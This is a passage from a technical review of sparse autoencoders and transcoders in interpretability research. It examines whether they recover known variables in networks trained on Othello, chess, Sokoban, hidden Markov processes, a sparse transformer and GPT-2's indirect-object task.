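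*Sparse but Wrong* produced mixed latents from perpendicular variables and removed them by correcting L0 alone, so a low L0 can cause mixing without superposition. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, SAEs missed rare variables even at the correct L0, so uneven frequencies can cause failures that a wrong L0 doesn't explain. Neither the claim that SAEs fail on dense variables nor the claim that they work with the right L0 fits all the results.

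Existing tests haven't separated the effects of density from those of superposition. Cui and colleagues varied density over the full range only in a very crowded layer, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied it among thousands of overlapping variables. None of the studies in the table combined dense, perpendicular variables with a dictionary much larger than the number of variables, the case where the L1 calculation predicts composed latents.

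A direct test would give 64 independent switches a dimension each and raise their density from 1% to 50%. It would keep the SAE's average L0 equal to the average number of switches that are on, and compare a dictionary of 64 latents with one of 1,024. If settings are the main cause of the failures, a BatchTopK SAE should learn one latent per switch at every density and in both dictionaries. If density is the cause, latents that represent combinations of switches should become more common as density rises, especially in the larger dictionary. Repeating the test with an L1 penalty would show how much the results depend on measuring sparsity that way.

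## Board state in Othello and chess models

Networks trained on board games come close to providing the missing test. The states of a board's squares are dense variables, and the layers are wide enough to store them separately. The SAEs trained on these networks also have many more latents than a board has squares. Unlike with synthetic data, nobody chose the variables, so the network may compute with something other than the states of the squares.

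### Othello as a dense set of variables

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The game starts with four discs in the centre, and no disc leaves the board.

OthelloGPT is a transformer with 8 layers of width 512, trained on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict the next move. Its input is only a list of moves, such as "D3, E3", not the board. In 2023, researchers found that linear probes could read the board from its activations if they labelled each disc "mine" or "theirs", relative to the player to move, instead of black or white. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) reports 99% accuracy for such probes. Each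 square has its own probe, with one direction each for "mine", "theirs" and "empty", for a total of 192 directions.

Each direction represents an on-off indicator. Every square is in exactly one state, so 64 of the 192 indicators are on for every input, an average density of one third. Over a full game, a square outside the centre is empty about half the time, so its "mine" and "theirs" indicators each have a density of about one quarter. An SAE with one latent per indicator would have an L0 of 64, or about 34 if its offset represented an empty board and it used latents only for discs.

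The layer has plenty of room for the board state. Two of a square's indicators determine the third, so the board needs at most 128 dimensions. When Lee and colleagues kept only the 120 most important dimensions of their probes, accuracy was still 99%. The board's variables are therefore few and dense and don't require superposition, although the layer also has to hold whatever else the network computes.

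### Nine of 180 indicators

*Studying the benefits and limitations of sparse auto-encoders for compositional reasoning tasks* (Girit and Rezaei, 2023) was an early attempt to apply SAEs to OthelloGPT. Its SAEs had five to seven times the reconstruction error reported for a small language model, at the same dictionary size and penalty. Girit and Rezaei didn't adjust for the size of the two networks' activations, so the error may be higher only because OthelloGPT's activations are larger.

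Early in 2024, other researchers tested directly whether an SAE finds the board state. They trained an OthelloGPT on 640,000 games, then trained an SAE with 1,024 latents on its layer 6. The SAE used an L1 penalty, shared its weights between encoder and decoder, and had no decoder offset. About 122 latents were active on an average input, which the researchers considered acceptable because it was enough to represent the 64 indicators that are on at any time.

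They scored each latent by its AUROC, the probability that the latent is more active on a random board where the indicator is on than on a random board where the indicator is off. Chance is 0.5, and they counted anything above 0.9 as a match. Linear probes passed this threshold for 180 indicators, all except the 12 for the central squares. The SAE had a matching latent for only 9 of the 180, all indicating that a square was empty. Its best latent for the colour of a disc reached 0.86, on a corner square.

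Across ten training runs with different random seeds, the SAE did best on the same squares, mainly the corners and the ring around the centre. Moves in that ring are available from the start of the game. The corners were the only squares where any latent passed the threshold for disc colour. A corner disc can never flip, so its colour depends only on who played there. For other squares, the network has to track every flip to work out the colour. Whether a square is empty depends only on whether anyone has played there. The SAE thus did best on the indicators that are easiest to work out from the list of moves.

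The threshold also rules out most composed latents. If a latent fires on a fraction r of the boards where an indicator is on, and on no others, its AUROC is (1 + r)/2, so it must fire on at least 80% of those boards to pass 0.9. One latent seemed to fire when the five squares from F2 to F6 were all white, and more weakly when E2 to E6 were. It carries information about all five squares, but each is often white without the other four, so the latent can't count as a match for any of them.

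Some readers blamed the training. The SAE was unusual in having shared weights and no offset, and it had seen little data. The network was also much weaker than the original OthelloGPT, predicting illegal moves about 5% of the time instead of 0.01%. When the experimenters separated the weights and tried earlier layers, the count rose from 9 to 33. But another group had trained SAEs of various sizes and penalties on layer 6 of the original OthelloGPT and reported results very similar to the first ones, so the weak network was probably not the main problem.

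A follow-up later that year kept the network and varied how the SAE enforces sparsity, this time on layer 3:

| Method | Indicators matched, of 180 |
|---|---|
| No sparsity penalty | 1 |
| L1 penalty | 29 |
| TopK, k = 85 | 34 |
| "Leaky" TopK, k = 70, which shrinks the remaining latents instead of zeroing them | 45 |

The ranking is tentative because the experimenter chose settings partly by educated guess. Sparsity clearly helps compared with no sparsity, but even the best method matched only a quarter of the indicators.

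Other readers questioned whether latents should be expected to represent single squares. One argued that the L1 penalty would favour latents for "A and B" and "A and not B" over a latent for A, much as the calculation for fair bits predicts. If so, simple combinations of latents should classify squares well. Another suggested that long runs of one colour might be common enough for a single latent for the whole run to incur a smaller penalty than several latents for its squares. A third had trained similar SAEs on the original network and found latents for single squares mostly in the middle layers. In later layers, latents more often represented a few nearby squares together. This reader thought this was natural because by the end the network only needs to compute which moves are legal.

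### Filling in the board from many latents

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether latents together represent the board state. They used the original OthelloGPT and a chess network with the same architecture, trained on 16 million human games. For each network, they trained more than 500 SAEs on the sixth layer, each with 4,096 or 8,192 latents.

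The first score, coverage, is the F1 of the best single latent for each property, such as "my disc is on C4" or "there is a knight on F3", averaged over all properties. The second score, board reconstruction, allows a latent to stand for several squares. Each latent is first assigned every property that holds at least 95% of the time when it fires. On new games, the board is filled in using the properties assigned to the active latents, so a latent for five white discs would fill in five squares. The score is the F1 of the resulting board.

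| | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best SAE, random network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Best SAE, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The SAEs represent most of the board state, but rarely with one latent per property. For chess, Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap between the two scores to latents that are precise for a configuration of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3. The reader of the earlier experiment had predicted this.

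The Othello coverage score understates the average F1. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) explains that the scoring code leaves out "empty" but still divides by all 192 indicators, so even a perfect SAE would score only 0.667. If the 2024 figures have the same ceiling, the average F1 on the scored indicators was about 0.78 for the best SAE and 0.41 for the random network. A latent that is always on gets an F1 of 0.40 for a variable with density one quarter, so the random network's score is about what a latent would get with no information about the board. A latent that never fires wrongly but misses about a third of the boards where its disc is present gets an F1 of 0.78. Leaving out "empty" also excludes all nine of the indicators found in the first experiment.

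Chess variables, by contrast, are sparse. With 12 types of piece and 64 squares, there are 768 possible properties, more than the layer's width, and at most 32 of them (4%) hold at once. SAEs are meant for variables like these, but coverage was only 0.48. Density can't explain the low coverage, which is more likely due to human players repeating the same openings, so that certain pieces often stand on certain squares together. The exact chess figures are uncertain because an appendix to the same paper gives 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction.

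The appendix also scores properties of the whole chess position:

| Property | Linear probe | Best latent, trained network | Best latent, random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| An en passant capture (a rare pawn move) is available | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| The player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| The player to move has both bishops | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| A given square is under threat | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
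| A given square is a legal destination | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.45 |

The SAE found the rare en passant property almost as well as the probe did, while an SAE on the random network found nothing comparable. The queen latent had an even higher F1, but this is weak evidence because players have their queen for much of the game and an SAE on the random network scored nearly as high.

The same paper introduced p-annealing, a change to the sparsity penalty. The penalty becomes

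λ(z₁ᵖ + z₂ᵖ + … + zₙᵖ)

where p starts at 1, which is the ordinary L1 penalty, and falls to 0.2 during training. As p approaches zero, the penalty comes closer to counting the active latents. This improved coverage compared with L1. It brought standard SAEs level with Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and which need 50% more computation.

But p-annealing still penalizes a composed latent less than separate latents for each bit. In the two-bit example, lowering p to 0.2 even cuts the composed latent's penalty from 1.41 to 1.07, while the penalty for one latent per bit stays at 2. The gains probably come from something else, possibly that p-annealing understates activations less than L1 does, as Karvonen and colleagues measured.

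Surprisingly, SAEs with 8,192 latents did better on both board scores than those with 4,096, although the two sizes were indistinguishable by reconstruction error and similar measures. Coverage should have fallen if the extra latents mainly represented combinations at the expense of single squares. Part of the improvement may be an artefact, because coverage uses the best latent for each property and a larger dictionary offers more candidates.

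### Eight SAE designs in 2026

Cao and colleagues compared eight SAE designs on the sixth layer of the original OthelloGPT, where a linear probe reads the board with 99.4% accuracy. The designs included L1, Gated, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, versions with p-annealing, and two newer types that activate latents by their closeness to stored examples. All had 8,192 latents. The researchers kept L0 between 184 and 260 to avoid confusing the effect of sparsity with that of design. Board reconstruction ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, so the design strongly affects how much of the board the latents represent.

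Coverage didn't improve in the same way. Across a sweep of 257 configurations, it peaked near 0.5, or about 0.75 after correcting for the ceiling. This is evidence against the view that better settings would give one latent per square. The usual explanation, an L0 that is too low, also fits poorly here, because the target L0 of 219 is more than three times the 64 indicators that are on at once. That target was the average of the L0 values at which each design scored best overall. It could still be too low if the layer holds many variables besides the board, or too high if it doesn't.

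The same paper tests whether SAEs help detect illegal moves. The experimenters replaced one move in a legal game with an illegal one and kept the moves that followed. They then measured the distance between the activations at each move and the next, relative to the usual distance at that point in a game. They treated unusually short distances after the replaced move as a sign that it was illegal. This measure distinguished illegal moves from legal ones with an AUROC of about 0.68 on raw activations and about 0.75 on the latents of the Gated SAE. Several other SAE designs also did better than raw activations.

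That is a real advantage for a method that uses no labels. But the distance depends on all the latents together, so the result doesn't show that any one latent represents "illegal move". A linear probe trained on labelled examples reached 0.94, so the activations contain much more information about legality than the distance captures.

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim for SAEs, concluding that they give more robust and better separated insights than linear probes. Its evidence is a comparison of heatmaps. The SAE maps show which squares the best latents classify with an AUROC above 0.7, a threshold a latent can pass by firing on just 40% of the boards it should fire on. The probe maps show which squares' probe directions resemble the network's individual neurons. The SAE maps have clearer patterns, such as corners and edges in the first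 layer, but the two kinds of map measure different things and have no common score.

Du and colleagues also found latents that seemed to track whether a disc is stable, meaning it can never flip again. The two highest scores, both about 0.95, were for corner squares. Any disc in a corner is stable, so these latents may only be detecting that the corner is occupied. The latents varied between seeds, and Du and colleagues suggest that "stability" may be a mixture of simpler properties.

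### What the network computes with

Squares meet the standard for true variables well. Lee and colleagues edited OthelloGPT's activations along the probe directions to flip or remove a disc, then checked whether the predicted moves matched the legal moves on the edited board. Across 1,000 positions, the model averaged close to zero wrong predictions, even when they edited several squares at once. They tried ten strengths for each edit on each position, which makes success easier, but edits along directions unrelated to the board would still be unlikely to produce so few errors.

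The representation also responds correctly to real moves. Cao and colleagues took 1,000 positions and compared a legal move that flips a particular disc with another that leaves it alone. The probe's output for that disc differed sharply between the two, as the rules require. The model doesn't seem to contain a second linear copy of the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, removed the two dimensions that a square's probe uses and trained a new probe on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they treat as chance.

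Even so, the 192 probe directions are not independent of each other. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that builds them from shared parts. It computes a matrix B from the activation and scores each combination of square s and state c as

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

where rₛ is a vector for the square and f_c is a vector for the state. With 52 numbers per square and 2 per state, this probe reaches 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the ordinary probes' parameters. Simply discarding the least important dimensions of the ordinary probes gives 85% at the same number of parameters. The comparison is a little uneven, because the factored probe reads 104 dimensions of the activation at that size and the reduced one only 80. The square vectors do reflect the board, though. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors are also its neighbours on the board, far more than in two control experiments.

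They don't claim that OthelloGPT itself uses separate parts for squares and states. If it does, an SAE could at best list the products, such as "C4 is mine", without showing what "C4 is mine" and "C4 is theirs" have in common. They wonder whether some of the latents that SAEs find are such interactions.

The main alternative to treating squares as the network's variables is a large set of local rules. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found evidence that the network works out the board with many independent rules, each confined to a small part of it. For instance, a neuron in an early layer fires after a particular kind of capture and helps flip the trapped discs in the network's representation. They couldn't rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm. A reader replied that such rules might be close to the best this architecture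 can do. Singh and colleagues found that neurons for the trapping condition are concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

The squares can still be real variables if the network computes them with local rules. A rule that flips C4 has to write its result somewhere, and later layers appear to read it from the probe directions. But a rule can also compute a new variable. To decide whether a move is legal, the network needs to detect patterns of the form "this square is empty, the next one or more in a line are theirs, and the one after that is mine". An Othello board has 960 such patterns, nearly twice the layer's width. If squares were independent, even the shortest pattern would hold on only about 3% of boards (½ × ¼ × ¼), and the longer ones much less often. Describing a position by its squares therefore takes many active variables, while describing it by these patterns takes only a small fraction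 of them.

The meaning of the SAE scores depends on which variables the sixth layer uses. If it computes with squares, a corrected coverage of 0.78 shows that SAEs often combine true variables, even though the layer has space for each one. If it already computes with patterns, a latent for an entire line may be correct, but coverage counts it as a failure. In that case, SAEs should also have latents for legal moves. The 2024 experimenters found some apparent examples, but several turned out to be detectors for empty squares, which score well because an empty square is often a legal move. Chess coverage of legal destinations was only 0.63, so that test doesn't clearly favour patterns either.

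Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, scored latents against rules instead of single squares. The network plays on a smaller, 6-by-6 board and has six layers of width 128. Zhang trained the SAEs to preserve the network's predictions rather than its activations, so training did not reward them for keeping information that later layers ignore. Replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's output left legal-move accuracy between 99.3% and 99.6%, compared with 99.62% originally. For each latent, Zhang looked for a decision tree that uses about 700 yes-or-no facts about the board and earlier moves to predict when the latent fires.

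| Layer | Latents with F1 above 0.99 | Latents with F1 above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 28.2% | 61% |
| 3 | 20.7% | 64% |
| 4 | 15.4% | 64% |
| 5 | 10.2% | 59% |
| 6 | 6.8% | 43% |

Zhang emphasises the first column and concludes that latents become harder to interpret with depth. In the second column, however, scores stay roughly constant or rise until the last layer. Most latents in the middle layers approximately follow some rule about the board. Many of the rules in the first layer amount to "nobody has played on this square yet", which is the same as "empty". Describing latents in deeper layers takes larger trees that combine many facts, even in the fifth layer, where a linear probe identifies the state of single squares with 98% accuracy.

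The middle layers therefore seem to contain both kinds of variable. Squares are easy to read, and the latents mostly describe combinations of squares. It is still unclear which kind the later layers depend on. Lee and colleagues showed that editing squares works, but editing a square also changes every pattern that includes it. A test that favours patterns would have to change a pattern's latent without changing the probes' reading of any square, and show that the predicted legal moves change accordingly. Zhang edited individual latents and saw predictions change, but only in six hand-picked cases from a single game, which is too few to settle the question.

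## Small networks whose variables are not superposed

When an SAE scores badly on OthelloGPT, it may have missed the network's variables, or the experimenters may have scored it against the wrong ones. The true variables are easier to identify in some smaller networks, because each one already has its own channel or neuron, or because the training data determine what the network has to track. These networks also make it easier to see how an SAE fails. It may have no latent for a variable, or it may return a poorer copy of a variable that could already be read directly from the network. Neither failure is inevitable, since SAEs with the right L0 exactly recovered perpendicular synthetic variables.

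### A network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. It can't pull them, so a single push can make a level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network with 1.29 million parameters to play on 10-by-10 grids with four boxes. It solved 99% of ordinary test levels and 77% of a harder set.

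The core of the network has three layers. Each layer stores 32 numbers per square and updates them with the same weights at every square. A channel is one of these 32 numbers taken over the whole grid, so it can be drawn as a map of the board.

Taufeeque and colleagues treated each square as a separate input of width 32. They trained TopK SAEs with k from 4 to 16 and dictionaries of 512 to 2,048 latents, and kept those that explained over 90% of the variance and whose latents made sense on inspection. In the last layer's SAE, with k = 8, four latents fired when the agent was about to move up, down, left or right. The researchers then noticed that four of the layer's channels already did the same. The table compares them with linear probes trained on all the channels.

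| Next move | Channel F1 | Probe F1 | SAE latent F1 | Channel recall | SAE latent recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Down | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Left | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Right | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

A single channel does about as well as a probe that can combine all 32, so there was almost nothing left to separate. The SAE latents score lower for every move, by 0.059 on average. They still clearly detect the moves, because each move has a density of about one quarter and a latent that always fired would score only about 0.40.

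The latents do worse than the channels almost entirely because of lower recall. Their average precision is 0.96, slightly above the channels' 0.94, but they miss about 26% of the moves while the channels miss 15%. One possible reason is the limit of eight active latents. Channel values in this kind of network are seldom exactly zero, so the SAE has to leave something out on most squares, and a latent that narrowly misses the top eight is set to zero. Another possible reason is that composed latents activate instead on some squares. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

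The same SAE had three other latents that the experimenters could interpret, and these scored almost as well as the channels. For target squares, the latent and the channel both scored 0.98. For unsolved targets and boxes, the latent scored 0.91 and the channel 0.93, and for solved targets, the latent scored 0.92 and the channel 0.93. Only four of the 100 squares are targets, so these variables are much sparser than the moves. This is what we would expect if density hurts SAEs, but the evidence is only seven variables that people picked out by eye.

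The solved and unsolved squares also share a channel, which is positive for one and negative for the other, so having two latents here isn't a mistake.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that, for the moves, "SAEs actually worsened interpretability", and the scores support this. They did learn from the SAE what to look for. But the layer has only 32 channels, and the smallest dictionary they tried has 512 latents, so looking through the channels first would have been less work.

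A follow-up did look through the channels, all 96 of them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, found that the network stores its plan in what they call path channels. If such a channel is high on a square, a box (or the agent) that reaches the square will leave it in the channel's direction. They sorted the channels by hand:

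| What the channel represents | Channels |
|---|---|
| Future path of a box, in one direction | 20 |
| Future path of the agent, in one direction | 10 |
| Paths in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next move | 8 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear pattern | 21 |

To check the labels, they erased the values a group of channels carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute them from the current view of the board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the gap.

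They also edited channels to make the agent choose a different move. This worked 99.7% of the time for the four channels that spread the next move across the whole board. For the box paths, editing channels worked 86.3% of the time and editing along probe directions worked 82.5% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. For the agent's own path, editing channels worked much better than editing along probe directions, at 53.2% against 20.7%. The moves and paths therefore pass the causal test for true variables. The main results also held in four other networks trained from different random starts.

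Having the variables in channels also made the weights readable. Some weights extend a path by one square in the channel's direction, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Others spread negative values back from obstacles to prune bad paths. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level.

However, the channels don't match the variables perfectly. "A box will leave this square to the right" has six channels, partly because some hold plans for a later box that will cross the same square. Another 29 channels mix directions, and 21 remain unexplained. None of the seven latents that the 2024 experimenters singled out represents the future path of a box. The SAE may have lost that variable, or it may have had latents for it that nobody recognised.

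### Beliefs about a few hidden states

Sokoban moves are on-off variables, but other small networks store graded quantities that are almost never zero, like the fifty numbers of the animal-drawing network. The best-studied examples are transformers trained on hidden Markov processes. Such a process moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols, so the best it can do is keep a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state.

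Suppose a process repeats three steps for ever: emit 0, emit 1, emit a random bit. An observer who starts with no idea of the position gives each step a probability of one third. If the first symbol is 1, it came from the second step with probability 2/3 and from the random step with probability 1/3. The next step is therefore the random one with probability 2/3 and the one that emits 0 with probability 1/3. In general, the update is

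new belief = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT)

where η is the old belief as a row of probabilities. The matrix T belongs to the symbol just seen, and its entry in row i and column j is the probability that state i emits that symbol and moves to state j.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer of width 64 on a process with three hidden states. A belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it is a point in a triangle and needs only two dimensions. Using linear regression, they found a plane in the last layer's activations where the points reproduced the fractal that the theory predicts. The fractal emerged gradually during training and vanished when they shuffled which belief went with which input.

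A second process emits two random bits and then 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Several of its 36 possible beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol, so the network doesn't need to distinguish them in its last layer. Shai and colleagues could not find the beliefs in that layer, but they found them in the combined activations of all the layers. An SAE trained on the last layer alone would miss this variable even if the SAE worked well.

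An SAE could represent a three-state belief with one latent per state, but all three would then be active on almost every input. With a larger dictionary, it can instead cover the triangle of possible beliefs with latents that each respond to one region. Levinson (2026) observed this in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, using TopK SAEs with 256 latents. The network had width 128 and learned to predict a mixture of five independent processes, whose beliefs together need at most about a dozen dimensions. In the example Levinson shows, one latent fires near one corner of the triangle and another near the opposite side.

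The beliefs were still there, spread over groups of latents. Levinson sorted the latents, without using labels, into groups whose directions lie in a common low-dimensional space. At the best setting, each of the five processes had its own group, and a linear regression on that group explained 31% to 89% of the variance in the belief, with an average of 61%. It is hard to say how much of the rest the SAE lost, because the task is deliberately difficult and the network itself may hold only a rough version of some beliefs. The fair comparison is with a probe on the raw activations.

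Researchers can use the same method to look for beliefs in a language model, where nobody knows the hidden states. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, Levinson found 13 groups of latents whose combined output was roughly triangular or tetrahedral. If the shape came only from latents covering different regions, the best single latent should predict the model's next word as well as the position within the shape does. The position predicted it better for five of the 13 groups, at least in part of the shape, but for none of three randomly formed groups. This shows that some groups carry more information about the next word than their best latent does, but it doesn't show that the model is tracking probabilities.

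*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) directly compares an SAE with raw activations. Small transformers learned a process with four hidden states and six symbols, in versions that differed in how clearly the symbols revealed the state. The method sorts activations into four clusters, treats the clusters as the hidden states and estimates the probabilities of moving between them. The table gives the error of those estimates as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

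| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Raw activations | SAE latents | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.117 | 0.359 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.258 | 0.359 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.416 | 0.359 |

In the middle row, the SAE loses about a quarter of the raw activations' advantage over random labels, so it is again a poorer copy of them. The bottom row can't be used to judge the SAE, because even the raw activations do no better than chance. These results come from a single SAE configuration, with 128 latents and two passes through its training data, so better training might close the gap.

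In the same experiments, probes recovered the beliefs about as well from an untrained transformer as from a trained one, and at least as well from the last four symbols alone. A successful probe therefore doesn't by itself show that a network learned to represent beliefs, because the probe can evidently compute a simple belief from recent symbols that any network passes along. This objection applies less to the fractal result, because its fit improved with training.

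### A sparse replacement that memorises

The SAEs discussed so far model a layer's activations. A transcoder is a similar network that predicts a layer's output from its input, so its latents are meant to stand in for the layer's computation. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, Olah (2025) asks whether these latents carry out the same computation as the layer.

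The layer in the example computes the absolute value of each input coordinate, which takes two neurons per coordinate:

|xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

These neurons are the true variables by construction, and nothing is in superposition. In the training data, each coordinate is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. The transcoder finds the right neurons easily, provided the sparsity penalty is close to a count of active latents. With an ordinary L1 penalty, it learns duplicates and is generally messier.

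Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the data. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a latent that fires on p and outputs p, and the latents for the first three coordinates stopped firing on p. The transcoder had memorised p, even though the original layer does not treat p specially.

A latent with activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) can memorise p. It equals 1 on p, so it can reproduce the layer's output exactly by itself, whereas representing the true neurons separately takes three active latents. But it computes that output differently from the layer. If the first coordinate drops to 0.9, the layer gives (0.9, 1, 1) for the first three coordinates, while the memorising latent gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), so an edit to one variable appears to change three.

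Memorisation needs both a repeated input, p, and a penalty for active latents. In Olah's experiments, the product of p's frequency and the penalty determined whether memorisation occurred. That makes sense, because the memorising latent saves two active latents each time p appears, so the total saving is proportional to that product. Composed latents reduce the penalty in the same way, but memorisation doesn't require the three variables to be dense in general, only that one particular combination of them is common.

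The proposed fix is to compare Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. On p, the true Jacobian is diagonal, because each output depends only on its own input, while the memorising latent fills in a whole block. Adding the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the loss penalises this. Computing it in full would be expensive, but the change along random directions gives an estimate at little cost:

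‖J_layer v − J_transcoder v‖², averaged over random v

With this term, the memorising latent disappeared, though the latents for the three coordinates remained slightly off. The transcoder can also match the Jacobian spuriously by learning latents with large weights and very negative biases, which affect the Jacobian while barely activating. In a network with superposition, matching the Jacobian perfectly may be undesirable, because neurons that serve several variables leave small traces of the other variables in it. Olah asks readers to treat all of this with low confidence.

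*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measured how well the Jacobians of six published transcoders match those of the Gemma 3 layers they replace. In late layers, the transcoders' cosine similarity was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than that of the layers' own neurons. Nearly all of the match there came from latents that closely resembled single neurons, so the faithful part of the transcoder largely reproduces neurons the model already had.

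### A language model with known neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) describes a language model whose neurons can serve as ground truth. The model writes simple children's stories. Each of its five layers has width 256 and a block of 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active may fire at once. These neurons are much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. Given a description of a neuron, another language model predicted where the neuron would fire with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in the ordinary model.

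These variables are many and sparse, with the average neuron firing on 0.1% of inputs. They are separate inside the block, but their outputs are added together in only 256 dimensions, so they are in superposition for an SAE that reads the block's output. Every output is a sum of at most eight vectors from a fixed list of 8,192, which meets the SAE's assumptions exactly and makes the testbed a useful control.

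The SAEs and transcoders both had 8,192 latents. The table gives the average cosine between each neuron's output vector and the closest learned direction.

| Sparsity rule | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 4 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| TopK, k = 8 | 0.464 | 0.709 |
| TopK, k = 16 | 0.469 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, k = 8 | 0.411 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, k = 8 | 0.365 | 0.559 |

A dictionary of random directions would score about 0.24 against random vectors in this many dimensions, so the SAEs learned something, but not much. With an average of 0.464, at most 52% of the neurons could have a match of 0.9 or better, even if all the others scored zero. By that standard the SAE missed about half of the variables or more, much worse than on the Sokoban moves. Density can't be the cause, and neither can a wrong k or dictionary size, since both settings were correct in the second row. Matryoshka SAEs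 did worst here, although they did best on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial test set.

The transcoder did better in every row, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to its being trained to reproduce a computation instead of a set of activations. They point out that it kept its lead when its sparsity rule differed from the model's. That doesn't quite rule out a simpler explanation, which is that the transcoder can copy the neurons' weights because, in every version, it applies a linear map to the same input as the neurons do. The SAE receives only the sum of the neurons' outputs and must infer from 256 numbers which eight of 8,192 neurons fired.

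## Evidence on dense variables in language models

If the sparse-tasks argument is right, SAEs should do better on language models than on board games, because a variable that is dense within one task is rare across text as a whole. Testing this requires a language task whose variables researchers have identified without using SAEs.

### One sentence pattern in GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. A 2022 study traced this behaviour to a few groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Some heads detect the repeated name, others send a signal that stops later heads from attending to it, and the last group copies the remaining name to the output.

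*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) describes each such prompt by three attributes: the repeated name, the single name, and which of the two comes first. If both orders are equally common, each order has a density of one half on these prompts. Individual names are much rarer, because there are about 100,000 combinations of two names and an order, which implies a couple of hundred names.

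They then built a dictionary with labels. The direction for "the single name is Mary" is

(mean activation when the single name is Mary) − (mean activation over all prompts)

and the other directions follow the same recipe. The overall mean plus three of these directions approximates any activation. To change Mary to Alice, one subtracts Mary's direction and adds Alice's. The benchmark for such an edit is to insert the activation from a prompt that really does contain Alice. For the single name and the order, the two interventions led to the same next word more than 80% of the time. For the repeated name the test had little resolution, because doing nothing often gave the same word too.

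The three attributes are therefore close to true variables for this task, and SAE latents can be compared with them. Makelov and colleagues trained some SAEs on the task's prompts and others on ordinary web text. An algorithm could remove and add whichever latents brought an activation closest to its target, choosing different latents for each prompt, so an SAE could succeed without having one latent per attribute.

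The task-trained SAEs could change the order and, to a small extent, the single name, but needed more latents swapped than the labelled dictionary. The web-trained SAEs often needed 32 or more changes, which sometimes replaced nearly the whole activation. They did about as well as task-trained SAEs whose decoder directions had stayed at their random starting values.

This result doesn't fit the sparse-tasks argument well. If the argument is right, an SAE trained on a single task should be the most likely to learn combinations, and one trained on all kinds of text the least likely, yet the web-trained SAEs gave worse control than the single-task ones. But the web-trained SAEs weren't very good. Most had an L0 between 2 and 12, and Makelov and colleagues say they didn't tune them exhaustively. This sentence pattern is also rare on the web, so an SAE with a limited dictionary may have learned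 few latents for it.

The interpretability scores were better, with many latents of both kinds having an F1 above 0.8 for some description in terms of the attributes. But a description could be a union of up to ten names, or 30 for the web-trained SAEs, so a latent could score well without representing any single name.

### What changed between the two versions

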